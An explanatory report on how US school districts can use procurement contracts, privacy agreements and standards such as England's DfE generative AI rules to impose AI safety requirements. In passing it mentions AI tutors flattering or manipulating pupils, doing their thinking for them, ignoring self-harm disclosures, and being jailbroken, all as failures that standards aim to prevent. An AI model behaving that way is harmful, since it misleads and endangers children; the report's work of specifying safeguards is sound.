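# Using school purchasing to enforce AI safety requirements

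## What schools can demand of a vendor, and why they do it by contract

Local public bodies called districts run most public schools in the United States and sign the contracts for the software their pupils use. A district can attach conditions to what it buys, such as limits on what the seller does with pupils' data or rules for how the product responds to a distressed child. Procurement is the process of choosing, contracting for, paying for and managing what an institution buys. A district cannot regulate an AI company, but it can decide whether to buy from one, which is why procurement matters for AI safety.

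The Federation of American Scientists, in *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*, argues that conditions of purchase can prevent harm that people would otherwise have to sue over. It is pessimistic about current practice, in which thousands of districts negotiate separately with sophisticated sellers, using procedures they designed for conventional software.

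Spending on AI in education is already large. Sequeira (2026), in *Schools Spend Billions on AI*, cites an estimate by the market-research firm Grand View Research that sellers of AI for education earned about $2.5 billion in the United States in 2025 and will earn more than $15 billion by 2033. The whole education technology market, including computers, took in almost $48 billion in 2024. These figures cover sellers' revenue from education generally, so districts pay less than these totals.

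### How a district buys software

A purchase usually starts when someone notices a need, such as flat middle school reading scores in Sumner County, Tennessee. According to Sequeira, the district tried an AI literacy tool called Coursemojo for five days in one sixth-grade classroom, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, and has kept using it. For districts that can't run such a pilot, EdSurge's *How District Leaders Make Edtech Purchasing Decisions* (2024) recommends making rival vendors give comparable demonstrations and scoring every product on a detailed rubric.

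If the price exceeds a threshold in state law, the district generally has to seek competing offers. For software, it often does so through a request for proposals (RFP), a document that describes the need and lists the conditions a bidder must meet. This is the best time to make demands because several companies are competing for the sale. But long lists of conditions make bidding more expensive. *Ed-Tech Purchasing Bottlenecks and Bureaucracy Probed in Report*, from EdWeek Market Brief, described RFPs that called for proposals of more than 100 pages, an expense that big companies absorb and small startups struggle with. A district that requires a lot of safety paperwork may end up with only large companies to choose from.

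Staff then review the offers. Sequeira reports that before schools may use a tool, the vendor must usually sign an agreement on how it will process data, complete a security questionnaire, and pass reviews by the district's legal, privacy and security staff. The school board votes on larger contracts and often leaves smaller ones to staff. Education Week reported in *More Than Calculators and Red Tape* (2019) that the chief financial officer in Upper Moreland, Pennsylvania, could sign anything above $100 and below the state's bidding threshold, and then sent the board periodic summaries. The last step is renewal, when the district can renegotiate or leave, though by then teachers may have built a year of lessons around the product.

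Districts with few staff use "piggybacking" agreements, a legitimate way to buy technology that other districts have already vetted. The Salinas schools, which had no procurement specialist, relied on them (EdTech Magazine, 2024). Piggybacking saves a district months, but any requirements the first district forgot to include will also be missing from the second district's agreement.

Much school purchasing is less careful than this. CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, surveyed 607 of them in early 2026 for its *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026) and asked how districts check that a new product will work with their existing systems. About half assign the check to a particular person and 43% write the requirement into their RFPs, but 24% have no established process. One respondent complained of supervisors and directors who bought technology without doing any research. Fallon,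 the head of the state education technology directors' association, made a similar complaint in Government Technology about superintendents who go out for a steak dinner and come back with a $2 million deal.

Some tools bypass this process entirely when a teacher opens a free account or pays for a subscription and accepts the company's standard terms. *AI in Education Procurement*, an undated RFP SchoolWatch guide for companies that sell to schools, counted more than 850 districts that had together spent over $5 million on AI tools in six months, or roughly $6,000 each. Only a handful of them had issued a formal RFP for AI. The count comes from a seller and deserves some caution, but purchases of that size are the kind that escape a board vote.

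Even a large central office can lose track of which programs its schools use. New York City requires its schools to use products that have passed a central vetting process. Route Fifty's *State audit slams NYC schools for lack of student data privacy oversight* (2026) reports that state auditors still faulted the city's oversight of student data, and that its education department agreed to create a process for tracking which programs individual schools actually use.

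### Who has a contract with whom

A vendor is any company that sells a product to schools, such as an AI tutor. When a pupil types a question into the tutor, the vendor's software typically adds its own instructions and passes the text to an AI model. In many cases, another company, the model developer, built and operates that model. Model developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The model's answer returns to the pupil through the vendor's software.

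The district has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the developer, but the district has none with the developer. The pupil has at most accepted some terms of use. Since a contract ordinarily binds only its parties, a district that wants the underlying model to behave differently has to get the vendor to change its product, switch models, or raise the matter with the developer.

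Sometimes the vendor is also the developer. Allentown, Pennsylvania, uses both Coursemojo and Gemini, and for Gemini it deals with Google, which built the model. This arrangement is common. In CoSN's survey, 53% of districts had projects to give teachers AI through productivity suites such as Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot, 41% had projects with instructional platforms, and 22% were researching or developing custom tools, which include chatbots built on a developer's model.

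A school product may be a thin layer over something made for consumers. In written testimony to the US Senate's education committee, Mote put the vast majority of education software in that category and argued that consumer chatbots indulge users where a teacher would make them struggle. A product can also change after the district has bought it. Bellwether's *The Leading Indicator* (2026) describes older education products gaining AI features alongside new products built around AI. In *Safety Review of AI Tools in Education* (2026), F3 Law advises districts to ask for notice whenever a vendor updates its terms in a way that could bring in AI, because the new use may go beyond what the district agreed to.

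### Why so much rests on the contract

The main federal law on student records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), regulates schools that receive federal education money. It does not regulate software companies in the same way. A school normally needs a parent's consent to give identifiable records to an outsider. The exception schools usually rely on, the "school official" exception, lets a vendor receive records without consent if it performs a service that the school would otherwise use employees for, has a legitimate educational interest in the records, and uses them under the school's direct control. A district has direct control over a private company only by agreement, so it passes its duty under FERPA on to the vendor by contract.

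Some uses of AI may fall outside the exception. F3 Law, which advises districts, warns that entering pupils' data into an "open" generative tool, one that adds the data to a knowledge base beyond the school, likely goes beyond any legitimate educational interest. The district would then need parents' consent.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) binds companies directly. An online service aimed at children under 13, or one that knows it is collecting their data, must first get verifiable consent from a parent. Under long-standing guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a school may give that consent in the parents' place when the service is for education. In 2024 the FTC proposed writing this into its regulations, but its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) left out all the school provisions for the time being. The FTC said the Department of Education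 was planning changes to the FERPA regulations that might conflict with them. PIPC, a privacy group, called that a "flimsy excuse" that leaves schools and parents uncertain. The amended rule has applied in full since April 22, 2026 (Dupree and Bates, *COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect*, 2026), but a school's power to consent still rests only on guidance.

States have gone further, and several of them prescribe what a school contract must contain.

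California's rule dates from the California Legislature's *AB 1584* (2014). The current text, which Eduverse reproduces in *Required contract terms for pupil records*, requires a district's contract to state that pupil records remain the district's property, ban any use the contract does not permit, describe security measures and breach notices, certify that the vendor will not keep the records after the contract ends, and ban using them for targeted advertising. A contract that lacks these terms becomes void if the party at fault does not fix it after notice.

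The regulations implementing New York's Education Law 2-d (New York State Education Department, 2019) require every contract that gives a vendor identifiable data to include a parents' bill of rights and a security and privacy plan that the district has accepted. The New York State Education Department's *Data Security and Privacy Plan* lists the plan's minimum contents, including whether the vendor will use subcontractors and how it will manage them. These requirements are not a policy on AI. Evans (2026) reports in *State lawmakers weigh testimony on use of artificial intelligence in schools* that, as of December 2, 2026, New York's legislators were still considering whether the state should have one.

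Illinois has the strictest paperwork requirements of the three. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 101-0516*, in force since July 2021, requires a written agreement before any pupil data goes to a vendor, and the school must publish that agreement within ten business days. The vendor must list the outside companies that receive the data and update the list twice a year. This list is one of the few ways a district can learn which developer's model a product uses. An agreement that breaks the law is void. But the act also allows "click-wrap" agreements, which someone accepts by ticking a box, so a contract can be valid without any negotiation.

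There is a decent case against relying so heavily on contracts. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse argues in *Privacy for every student* that a statewide minimum standard should replace vendor-by-vendor negotiation, and that a child's protection shouldn't depend on whether somebody caught a bad clause. The group sponsored a California bill on that model, AB 1159, which the governor signed on September 10, 2026. The law directly prohibits companies from using pupils' identifiable data to train generative AI, and it lets pupils sue if they have suffered actual harm. It also widens the definition of a covered company to include one "working on behalf of" a school vendor, which might cover some model developers. By California's usual calendar, the school provisions take effect in January 2027.

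A legal minimum for data use is valuable, but the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *AB 1159* (2026) shows why a careful district would still want a contract. The ban on AI training is in a list of prohibitions, and the next subdivision provides that the list does not prohibit a company from using information to develop or improve its own service. Courts would have to decide how much training this exception allows, but a district can prohibit that training with one sentence in a contract. The law also exempts general-audience services that were not designed or marketed for schools, which seems to include ordinary consumer chatbots.

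### Four kinds of requirement

"AI safety" covers several different demands that a school might make, and contract law has caught up with only some of them.

| Kind of requirement | What a district might demand | Mandatory contract term in California, New York or Illinois? |
|---|---|---|
| Data use | No sale of pupils' data; no training of AI models on them | Yes, all three restrict use, though not always AI training by name |
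| Security | Safeguards against intrusion; prompt notice of a breach | Yes, all three |
| Behavior toward pupils | A tutor that does not pose as a friend, and that alerts an adult when a child writes about self-harm | No |
| Evidence from testing | Error rates; results for different groups of pupils; an independent evaluation | No |

Education contracts have traditionally dealt with data use and security, partly because information in a gradebook program or a store of pupil records can be leaked or sold, but the software does not talk to a child. Newer AI rules often extend the same concern with data. Allentown requires that chat logs remain the district's exclusive property and that vendors promise not to train models on student data. New York City has a similar ban on training and also requires vendors to disclose what their AI tools can do, which at least touches on the tools' behavior.

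Requirements about how a product behaves are less developed. F3 Law tells districts to ask before buying whether a product monitors and responds to threats that a pupil makes against himself or others, but this is not yet a standard that products must meet. California has started to legislate on behavior directly. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) includes SB 1119, now signed, which prohibits companion chatbots that children use from encouraging harmful conduct, claiming to be human or simulating romance. The law is about companion chatbots, so a district that wants the same promises from a homework tutor would be wise to write them into its contract.

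Testing evidence is the weakest of the four. In CoSN's survey, 55% of districts required vendors to provide information about safety, 41% required information about whether a product's design rests on evidence, and 31% required no information on any of the five qualities listed in the question. These requirements are also easy to meet, since a vendor can satisfy them with an attestation (its own signed statement). The Federation of American Scientists says standard school purchasing rarely includes a structured review of training data or of how a product performs for different groups of pupils. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* finds that schools are buying quickly, often with little independent evidence about long-term learning. After AI deals went wrong in Los Angeles and San Diego, the researcher Stephen Aguilar argued in The Markup's *California's Two Biggest School Districts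 Botched AI Deals* (2024) that the companies should have to prove their products are worth the money, which none of the three state contract laws requires.

### What gives a school buyer power

A vendor can always decline a condition. Whether it does depends mostly on what it stands to lose.

Large districts have leverage over vendors because they buy in volume. In September 2026, New York City, the largest school system in the country, announced a moratorium on student-facing generative AI that covered nearly 600,000 pupils (Klein, 2026, *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools*). Few vendors could ignore that. A district with 2,000 pupils doesn't have that leverage, and most of the country's buying power is spread across small districts like it. Districts therefore pool their terms, for instance through the National Data Privacy Agreement, a model contract on student data.

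A buyer also needs a credible threat to leave, and size alone isn't enough to make the threat credible. Chicago's schools have made refusal practical by blocking unapproved outside AI products from their network since December 2025. Elsewhere, districts often can't easily leave. The Federation of American Scientists points to contracts that lock districts in, and the problem is worse when the AI is part of a suite that already handles the district's email and documents, because the district may be able to reject one feature but can't reject the supplier. Districts are also unlikely to walk away if they feel pressure to adopt AI. Dacia Toll, a co-founder of Coursemojo, told Sequeira that some districts feel they are falling behind if they aren't actively adopting it.

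Bad publicity can hurt a vendor well beyond one contract, and the Illinois rule that schools publish their agreements lets parents and other districts compare them. But publicity also hurts the buyer. The Los Angeles school district paid $3 million for a chatbot from AllHere, which went bankrupt and whose founder faced fraud charges. The district's superintendent later resigned. EdWeek Market Brief found that fear of scandal and lawsuits is common in school purchasing. Officials with that fear have some reason to drop a failed product quietly.

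Legal backing helps schools most when it makes a contract term non-negotiable. A vendor that wants to sell in California can't bargain over who owns pupil records, because a contract without that clause can become void. But enforcement is limited. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the student privacy act, according to Eduverse's *Illinois — Student Online Personal Protection Act (SOPPA, 105 ILCS 85)*. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026) counts one public enforcement action in a decade of California's school privacy law. State policy on AI itself is mostly advisory. By December 2025, 35 states and territories had official guidance for schools, all of it nonbinding, according to NASBE's *How State Policy Can Help Teachers Use AI Well*. Fewer than one in five district technology leaders in CoSN's survey wanted formal state requirements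 on student safety or data privacy in AI tools, partly because leaders expect mandates to come without funding.

A district's lack of knowledge weakens all of these advantages. Mark Schneider of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Sequeira that providers always know more about a product than districts do. A district can have many pupils, other vendors to choose from and the law on its side, and still sign a poor contract because nobody on its staff knew which failure to ask about.

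## Pooling buyers behind one agreement

A district that doesn't know which failure to ask about can copy its terms from a district that does. In 2015 a group of Massachusetts districts founded the Student Data Privacy Consortium to make this easy. The consortium publishes model data privacy agreements and runs an online registry where districts can look up agreements others have signed. It belongs to the Access 4 Learning Community, a non-profit whose members include software companies as well as schools.

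The Future of Privacy Forum's *The First National Model Student Data Privacy Agreement Launches* reported that schools typically used hundreds of companies a year, that 43 states had passed more than 130 student privacy laws in five years, and that few districts could hire lawyers and technologists to negotiate with every company. Vendors also had trouble meeting contract terms. For example, a company that deletes data as soon as it stops needing it can't return everything when the contract ends. Some small companies without lawyers signed contracts they knew they couldn't keep, so their customers didn't get the protection they had been promised.

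### From state forms to a national one

The consortium started with a common set of clauses, but schools and states soon asked for versions that fitted their own laws. In 2018, F3 Law and CITE, an association of California's school technology staff, produced that state's version to offset the unequal bargaining power between districts and large technology companies. More than 1,000 California districts came to use it. Other states borrowed from California and Massachusetts, and eventually 13 states had very similar agreements, according to Access 4 Learning Community's *National Data Privacy Agreement v2* (2025). A group of lawyers, district officials, company representatives and nonprofits then drafted the National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA), which the consortium released in the summer of 2020.

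Version 2 was out by April 2024, when WSIPC's *Version Two of SDPC's National Data Privacy Agreement is Here!* (2024) announced it to schools in Washington State. Its drafters, who again included vendors, aimed to address common edits to version 1, according to *A4L Community Announces Major Milestones*, a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy. Version 2.1 came in April 2025 and version 2.2 in November 2025. Districts adopt new versions slowly. For example, the *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement* (2026) between ClassDojo and Manor Independent School District in Texas still uses a version 1 form.

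Since version 2, the NDPA has come in three variants, which differ in who may change the text and whether other districts can then join.

| Variant | Changes to the standard clauses | Can other districts join? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | Yes; the vendor must allow it |
| Vendor-specific | Changes that the state alliance approves, or lets districts approve | Yes, if the vendor agrees |
| District-modified | Changes that one district and the vendor make for that district alone | No |

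A state alliance is the consortium's branch in a state. If a district negotiates a stricter term with a vendor without the alliance's approval, neighboring districts can't sign up to it. They have to negotiate the same term again or persuade the alliance to adopt it. An alliance can attach a supplement of state terms to every agreement, but the guide to version 2 says this supplement should contain only what specific laws or regulations require. A rule about how a chatbot responds to a distressed child would therefore need to be required by state law or added to the contract another way.

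### How a second district joins

The general offer of terms is a form at the back of the agreement, called Exhibit E, by which a vendor offers other districts the privacy terms it has agreed with one. It works like this:

1. One district, called the originating district, signs the full agreement with the vendor. The vendor also signs the general offer. Version 1 let vendors leave the offer out, but Murray (2024), in *NDPA v2*, explains that the standard form no longer does. A vendor that objects has to use one of the other two variants.
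2. The originating district uploads the agreement and the offer to the registry.
3. A second district, called the subscribing district, finds them there. It normally has to be in the same state, although some agreements cover several states.
4. The subscribing district signs a separate service agreement with the vendor, countersigns the offer and sends it to the vendor. It now has the same privacy terms as the first district. It doesn't automatically get the same price or schedule.

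The vendor can withdraw the offer only on certain grounds. Norton City Schools and ClassDojo's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement* (2025), which builds on version 1, allows withdrawal if there is a material change in privacy law or in the vendor's products, or if three years have passed since the vendor signed. Access 4 Learning Community's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement Version 2.0* drops the three-year ground and makes clear that a withdrawal doesn't affect districts that have already accepted.

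Under Version 1, districts that join late are covered for less time. The Norton agreement lasts three years, and a subscribing district is covered only for the term of the original agreement, so a district that joins in month 30 gets six months of protection before it needs a new one. Version 2.2 fixes this by keeping the agreement in force for as long as the vendor holds the data.

A vendor can also add products to a signed agreement, including ones with new capabilities, by notifying the originating district and every subscriber. Any district that doesn't object in writing within 30 days accepts the change. A company could use this process to bring an AI feature under an old agreement. Districts don't have to buy the addition, but a subscriber that objects to it must deal with the vendor alone and may end up negotiating a replacement agreement, which it joined the pool to avoid.

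### The saving in paperwork

If 500 districts each negotiate with the same 200 vendors, they need 100,000 negotiations. With a general offer, one district negotiates with each vendor and the other 499 countersign, which takes 200 negotiations and 99,800 signatures.

The Student Data Privacy Consortium assumes that a negotiation takes one hour of legal time on each side at $250 an hour. On that assumption, the separate negotiations would take 200,000 hours and cost $50 million, while the 200 shared ones would cost $100,000. If each countersignature takes a staff member five minutes, countersigning would add about 8,300 hours across the 500 districts, but pooling still removes most of the work.

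The consortium says districts and vendors have signed or joined more than 222,000 standard agreements since 2016. It applies the same rate to all of them and estimates savings of over $111 million. The estimate is rough. It allows an hour per agreement, which is far too little for a hard negotiation, but it also assumes that every district would otherwise have paid someone to negotiate. Many would probably have clicked "accept" on the vendor's own terms. Those districts saved no legal fees, but they gained a contract with real limits.

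Adoption has grown quickly. Access 4 Learning Community (2022) reported over 67,000 agreements in the registry and said the NDPA was in use in 34 states. By April 2024, WSIPC put the registry at more than 130,000 agreements. The consortium now lists participating districts in 40 states, and EdLaw's *National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA)* counts 28 state alliances supporting the form. Wallis (2026), in *Testimony to the Vermont House Commerce Committee*, gave a higher total of 275,000 agreements, which doesn't match the consortium's page.

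These totals are a poor guide to how much of a district's software the agreements cover. WSIPC's 2024 count included more than 12,000 schools and districts, with an average of about 11 agreements each. Wallis, who runs technology for the Mount Mansfield district in Vermont, told legislators that his district uses over 110 tools. Unless Mount Mansfield is very unusual, the typical participant has agreements for only a small part of the software its pupils and teachers use.

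### The ClassDojo agreement

ClassDojo makes an app that teachers use to message families, share pupils' work and give feedback points for behavior. The company says that more than 95% of American schools with pupils up to eighth grade use it in classrooms. District officials who negotiate with ClassDojo are therefore often bargaining over an app their teachers already use.

The Education Cooperative (TEC) is a non-profit that negotiates data privacy agreements for districts. Wallis's district pays it $1 per pupil a year to draft agreements, watch for changes in vendors' terms and hold vendors to what they signed. *Schools in NYS have a new way to protect student data privacy* (DeCandia, 2024) reports that New York State bought a membership in Access 4 Learning for all its schools in November 2023 and that TEC is helping them use it.

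According to ClassDojo's *Another big win for student data privacy*, TEC's lawyers and ClassDojo's staff worked on their agreement for months. ClassDojo signed it on July 31, 2025, and the superintendent in Norton, Ohio, signed the next day. The agreement covers 11 states, from Maine to Nebraska, and districts there can join by countersigning. ClassDojo advertises the arrangement as "no redlines, no delays", meaning that no district will send back edits. This is convenient for a small district, but it also means any bargaining over the terms took place before most districts joined.

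TEC did get two protections for them. The main text lets ClassDojo use student data for purposes stated in its service agreement, which consists of ClassDojo's own terms. The supplements for all 11 states delete that permission and require criminal background checks for employees who have direct contact with students. Since the wording is the same in every state, it looks more like TEC's policy than the work of 11 legislatures. A small district on its own would have had trouble getting either term.

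The agreement also benefits ClassDojo. It is labeled "Modified", and one addition excludes from student data any information a child or parent enters through a home account, independently of school. The standard form that Corel, a maker of graphics software, signed with Wallis's district in 2023 starts the same clause without that exclusion. ClassDojo's description of its services also leaves out its AI tools for parents, its live tutoring and the home version of its virtual playground. It does include AI tools for teachers and any future services the company adds. The district's contract therefore protects only part of what a child does in ClassDojo, even though the family may see a single app.

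### Whether pooling raises the standard

Pooling can cut the cost of reaching an agreement, and the evidence for this is strong. It can also get buyers better terms than they would have won separately, but the evidence for that is mixed, and it is weakest on AI.

Pooling has clearly raised the minimum protections that vendors accept. Corel sells general-purpose design software, and Wallis doubts that such companies think of themselves as education vendors. Yet Corel accepted a ban on selling student data, a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches and a duty to delete data when the contract ends. A single district buying drawing software for a middle school class would more likely have gotten the company's ordinary terms.

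Later versions are stricter in some ways and weaker in others. Version 1 forms gave a vendor up to 45 days to answer a district's request to see or correct a pupil's data, and version 2.2 allows 30. Version 1 also let a district audit the vendor's security, and the Future of Privacy Forum warned in 2020 that many districts might audit one company at the same time. The current text, Williams's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement*, instead has the vendor conduct or arrange a yearly audit and give districts a redacted copy of the report on request. This is more practical for a company with thousands of customers, and more districts may read a report than would have sent an auditor, but it is a weaker check because the vendor controls the audit.

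The drafting process helps explain why the terms settle near what most vendors will accept. A subcommittee of at most two vendor representatives, two alliance representatives and two neutral members drafts each new version, so buyers can't outvote sellers without the neutral members. Giving vendors this role makes sense because a model contract that few companies will sign saves nobody any work. But it also makes the subcommittee unlikely to propose a requirement that most vendors oppose.

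The agreement's limits are clearest on AI, which the standard clauses don't mention. EdLaw found no clause on training AI models in the standard version 2.2, although the general rule that vendors may use student data only to provide their services probably restricts such training. The standard clauses also don't cover how a product behaves toward a pupil or require any testing beyond security. A district that wants such terms has to add them. If it does so alone, it moves to the district-modified variant and can't share the result.

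An alliance could change this without waiting for a new national version. It could approve a common set of AI terms as a vendor-specific change, or attach them as a separate appendix, which the consortium's guide allows for state purposes. It would then negotiate once with each vendor, and every district in the state could benefit. Dutch education cooperatives, which also pool buyers, went beyond contract terms and got Google to change how its products handle data. They did this by bargaining over specific faults in a product rather than circulating a form.

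### Where it goes wrong

Because countersigning an existing agreement takes little effort, it is easy to sign without reading. According to Wallis, TEC provides legal review, negotiation and monitoring of contracts. But ClassDojo describes itself as part of TEC's network of more than 1,800 "vetted" tools, which a hurried official could take to mean that somebody has tested them for safety. The consortium's guide states that nobody guarantees the NDPA complies with every applicable law and that users assume all the risk. Free access doesn't make districts careful buyers. Any Vermont district can use the state alliance at no cost, but Wallis conceded that not all of them have the same level of oversight.

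Large vendors can also add so much of their own text that the common form becomes partly theirs. ClassDojo's *Student Data Privacy Addendum (DPA)* tells districts to send in their alliance's NDPA. ClassDojo then reviews any state terms and returns its own list of changes, description of services and schedule of data. It offers districts outside the consortium a separate agreement that they can sign online, and OpenAI also has its own student data agreement. Smaller companies rarely have this option. The Future of Privacy Forum worried that the NDPA could keep them out of the market because they have little chance to negotiate away clauses that don't fit their products. The form was meant to offset the power of large technology companies, but it may restrict small vendors more than large ones.

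Districts can pool refusals less easily than signatures. The Student Data Privacy Consortium lists a case as "Declined" in its registry when a district and vendor reached no agreement and the district isn't using the product. Other districts could take such an entry as a warning about the vendor, but it doesn't commit them to refuse too. If the next district signs the vendor's terms, the vendor has lost only the sale to the district that refused.

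### A contract compared with a pledge

Companies have also made promises to all schools at once. In 2014 the Future of Privacy Forum and the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, launched the Student Privacy Pledge. Companies that signed promised publicly not to sell students' personal information or use it for targeted advertising, among other things. More than 400 eventually signed.

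Districts weren't parties to the pledge, so they couldn't end a contract or sue merely because a company had broken it. Enforcement depended mainly on the FTC and state attorneys general, who can act against companies that deceive the public. The forum itself could only remove a company from the list, as it did with Illuminate Education in 2022 after a breach at the company exposed data on hundreds of thousands of New York City pupils. The forum retired the pledge in 2025, citing changes in education technology and policy, including the rise of AI.

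Under the NDPA, by contrast, a district can terminate both the privacy agreement and the service contract if the vendor breaches any privacy term, and can take disputes to its own county's courts. The terms also bind any company that buys the vendor, and a trade group can't retire them. But a district has to notice a breach before it can use these rights, and only districts that signed have them. The pledge applied to a company's dealings with every school, including schools where a teacher had opened a free account and nobody had negotiated terms.

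## Choosing what an AI product must do

An AI tutor could satisfy every standard clause of the National Data Privacy Agreement and still do a child's homework for them, or answer a message about self-harm with the next algebra problem. To prevent such failures, a buyer needs requirements for how the product behaves, and few districts have staff who could write them from scratch. The most detailed set to borrow from comes from the Department for Education, which oversees schools in England.

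### The English standards

The Department for Education published the first version, *Generative AI* (2025), on January 22, 2025, and called its contents "expectations". This version had seven headings, mostly about data, security and harmful content. A year later the department renamed the expectations "standards" and asked vendors to state each product's purpose. *Generative AI* (2026) keeps the seven original headings, with some changes, and adds four about effects on pupils.

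| Original heading | Main requirements in the 2026 version |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Block harmful content throughout a conversation, including in images, other languages and misspellings |
| Monitoring and reporting | Log prompts and responses; alert staff when a pupil seeks harmful content or discloses a possible risk |
| Security | Resist "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions); test new versions before release |
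| Privacy and data protection | Study the risks to people's data; make no commercial use of personal data without a lawful basis |
| Intellectual property | Don't train models on pupils' or teachers' work without the copyright owner's permission |
| Design and testing | Test with a realistic range of users, including children if the product is for them |
| Governance | Assess risks, handle complaints and make safety policies available |

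The filtering rule became stricter. In 2025 a vendor could rely on a separate filter that worked on top of its product, but under the new rule vendors must build the filter in. The law firm Stone King welcomed the change in *The DfE updates its Gen AI Product Safety Standards*.

The four new headings cover harms that a content filter would miss. More than 1,000 pupils took part in discussions in schools before the update, according to slides in the Department for Education's *Generative AI in Education* (2026).

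Under "cognitive development", a product should start with hints, ask the pupil to try a step, and by default give final answers or complete worked examples only after a "genuine learner attempt". It should also report when pupils get it to do their thinking for them. The vendor should publish a plan for measuring how the product affects children's development.

The standards on emotional and social development are meant to stop pupils from becoming attached to software. Products should avoid human names, avatars and phrases like "I think", except in short role-plays such as language practice. They should not prompt pupils to talk about their feelings. They need time limits that a pupil can't bypass, and they should notify the school's safeguarding lead (the staff member responsible for child protection) if a pupil seems to be growing dependent.

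Under "mental health", products should detect signs of distress, such as mentions of suicide, phrases like "no one will help" and spikes in use at night. Depending on the signs, the product should point the pupil to support or alert the safeguarding lead, and its reply should always direct the pupil to human help. Education Business' *DfE updates AI safety expectations for schools* (2026) reported that Education Secretary Bridget Phillipson linked this standard to high-profile cases involving chatbots and self-harm.

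The requirements on manipulation apply to teachers' tools as well as pupils'. They rule out flattery, unjustified confidence, using guilt to motivate users, layouts that steer users to paid options, and designs that prolong use to raise revenue.

### Whether anyone has to comply

The standards are guidance, so a company can ignore them and a school can still buy from it. Under each of the seven original headings, the department lists laws or official rules that a product could help a school or vendor follow, such as data protection law. It lists none under the four new headings, so the newest requirements, the ones about behavior, have the least legal support.

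In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government was making sure that AI features in platforms such as Google Workspace were disclosed to schools and parents. The minister answered that the department continued to "encourage" companies to comply with the standards and was considering a consultation on certification (Parallel Parliament, *Primary Education*, 2026). The government also rejected amendments to a schools bill that would have introduced clear standards for classroom technology, as the children's rights group 5Rights complained in *UK government declines to introduce EdTech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked*.

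The government went further on November 10, 2026, when it set out plans for a certification scheme that the department would run itself. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that taking part may become a legal requirement if few companies volunteer. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that the proposals would require companies to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children".

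One government contract already requires AI tools to meet the standards. In April 2026 the government invited companies to develop AI tutors for pupils aged about 13 to 15, offering up to eight of them £300,000 each, a total of at most £2.4 million. The press release, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, says the tools "must meet" the standards. The money pays for research and development. Any purchase of finished tutors would happen separately, according to the tender notice reproduced in Stotles' *AI Tutoring Tools Reading Room*.

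Some vendors advertise compliance anyway. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026) published a table showing how its AI platform meets each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had a head start because they had worked with the department on the standards. The platform is also for teachers, and three of the four new headings apply only to products for pupils. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspected that many tools then in schools would not yet meet the new sections. A school can't confirm compliance just by reading a vendor's table. The EDDS Institute told Parliament that existing certification and procurement schemes rely heavily on vendors' own documents, with little independent checking of how systems behave.

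### Two other lists

Safer Technologies for Schools (ST4S) is a joint program of Australian and New Zealand education authorities. It reviews products, mainly through a questionnaire, and gives a badge to those that meet its minimum standards. It introduced AI criteria in 2024 and revised them slightly in version 2024.1 (Safer Technologies 4 Schools, 2025). Vendors must keep training on users' data off by default and test for jailbreaking, leaks of personal information and inappropriate output. They must also appoint an AI ethics lead who is independent of the developers and handles complaints. The pilot announcement, *Pilot of the New AI Module for the ST4S Framework*, adds that young people must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI.

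ST4S also has a list of uses that it won't assess. The AI section of Safer Technologies 4 Schools' *ST4S Excluded / High Risk List* includes:

- facial recognition, voice cloning and the prediction of emotions or learning difficulties
- monitoring of pupils' behavior, concentration or web browsing
- decisions about enrollment, scholarships or discipline
- general chatbots that aren't designed for schools or that schools can't restrict
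- health or wellbeing advice, including anything a young person could reasonably take for it.

A product can be excluded without being dangerous. The general section excludes smoke alarms, for example, and some uses are on the list because the scheme has no suitable criteria for them yet. But a school that wants an excluded kind of AI product can't rely on an ST4S badge and has to do its own review.

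The *Artificial Intelligence Declaration Addendum* (2025) from Prince George's County Public Schools, a large district in Maryland, is a short form that becomes part of the vendor's contract. The vendor either declares that its product has no AI features or attaches answers to ten demands. A vendor whose product has AI features must identify the AI models it uses, the sources of their training data, and every subcontractor that processes data, with the location. It must also explain how to turn off each generative feature.

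The district may disable AI features, commission an outside audit at any time, and end the contract over any breach. The vendor must fix audit findings within 60 days at its own cost. It must also notify the district "within 60 days of the release" of a new version with AI, so pupils could use a feature for almost two months before the district hears of it. The vendor must give advance notice only when the district can't switch the new feature off.

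| Requirement | England | ST4S | Prince George's County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training with pupils' data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for harmful output | Yes, before each release | Yes, including jailbreak tests | Yes, through the vendor's own monitoring |
| Pupils can tell that it is an AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alert to staff about self-harm | Yes | Not among its published key criteria | No |
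| Hints before answers | Yes | Not among its published key criteria | No |
| Independent AI ethics lead | No | Yes | No |
| District can switch AI features off | No | Not among its published key criteria | Yes |
| Binding on the vendor by contract | No | No, but the badge depends on it | Yes |

All three limit data use and expect some checking for harmful output. Only England has detailed rules on how a tutor should treat a child, and only Prince George's County has made its list a term of the contract. A district could attach the English rules to a form like Prince George's County's.

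That would take some editing because the lists conflict over how closely software should watch children. An AI tutor in England should look for "negative emotional cues" and report on each pupil's engagement. ST4S excludes services that predict emotions or monitor pupils' mental state, so a tutor built for England might not be eligible for its badge. The Maryland form bans linking generated outputs to individual pupils, yet an alert about a child at risk is useless without the child's name. A pupil who learns that the tutor reports her feelings may take them to a consumer chatbot at home instead. A reasonable compromise is to allow named alerts for serious risks, let only child-protection staff read them, set a date for deleting them, and leave out general scoring of pupils' moods.

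### From a principle to a test

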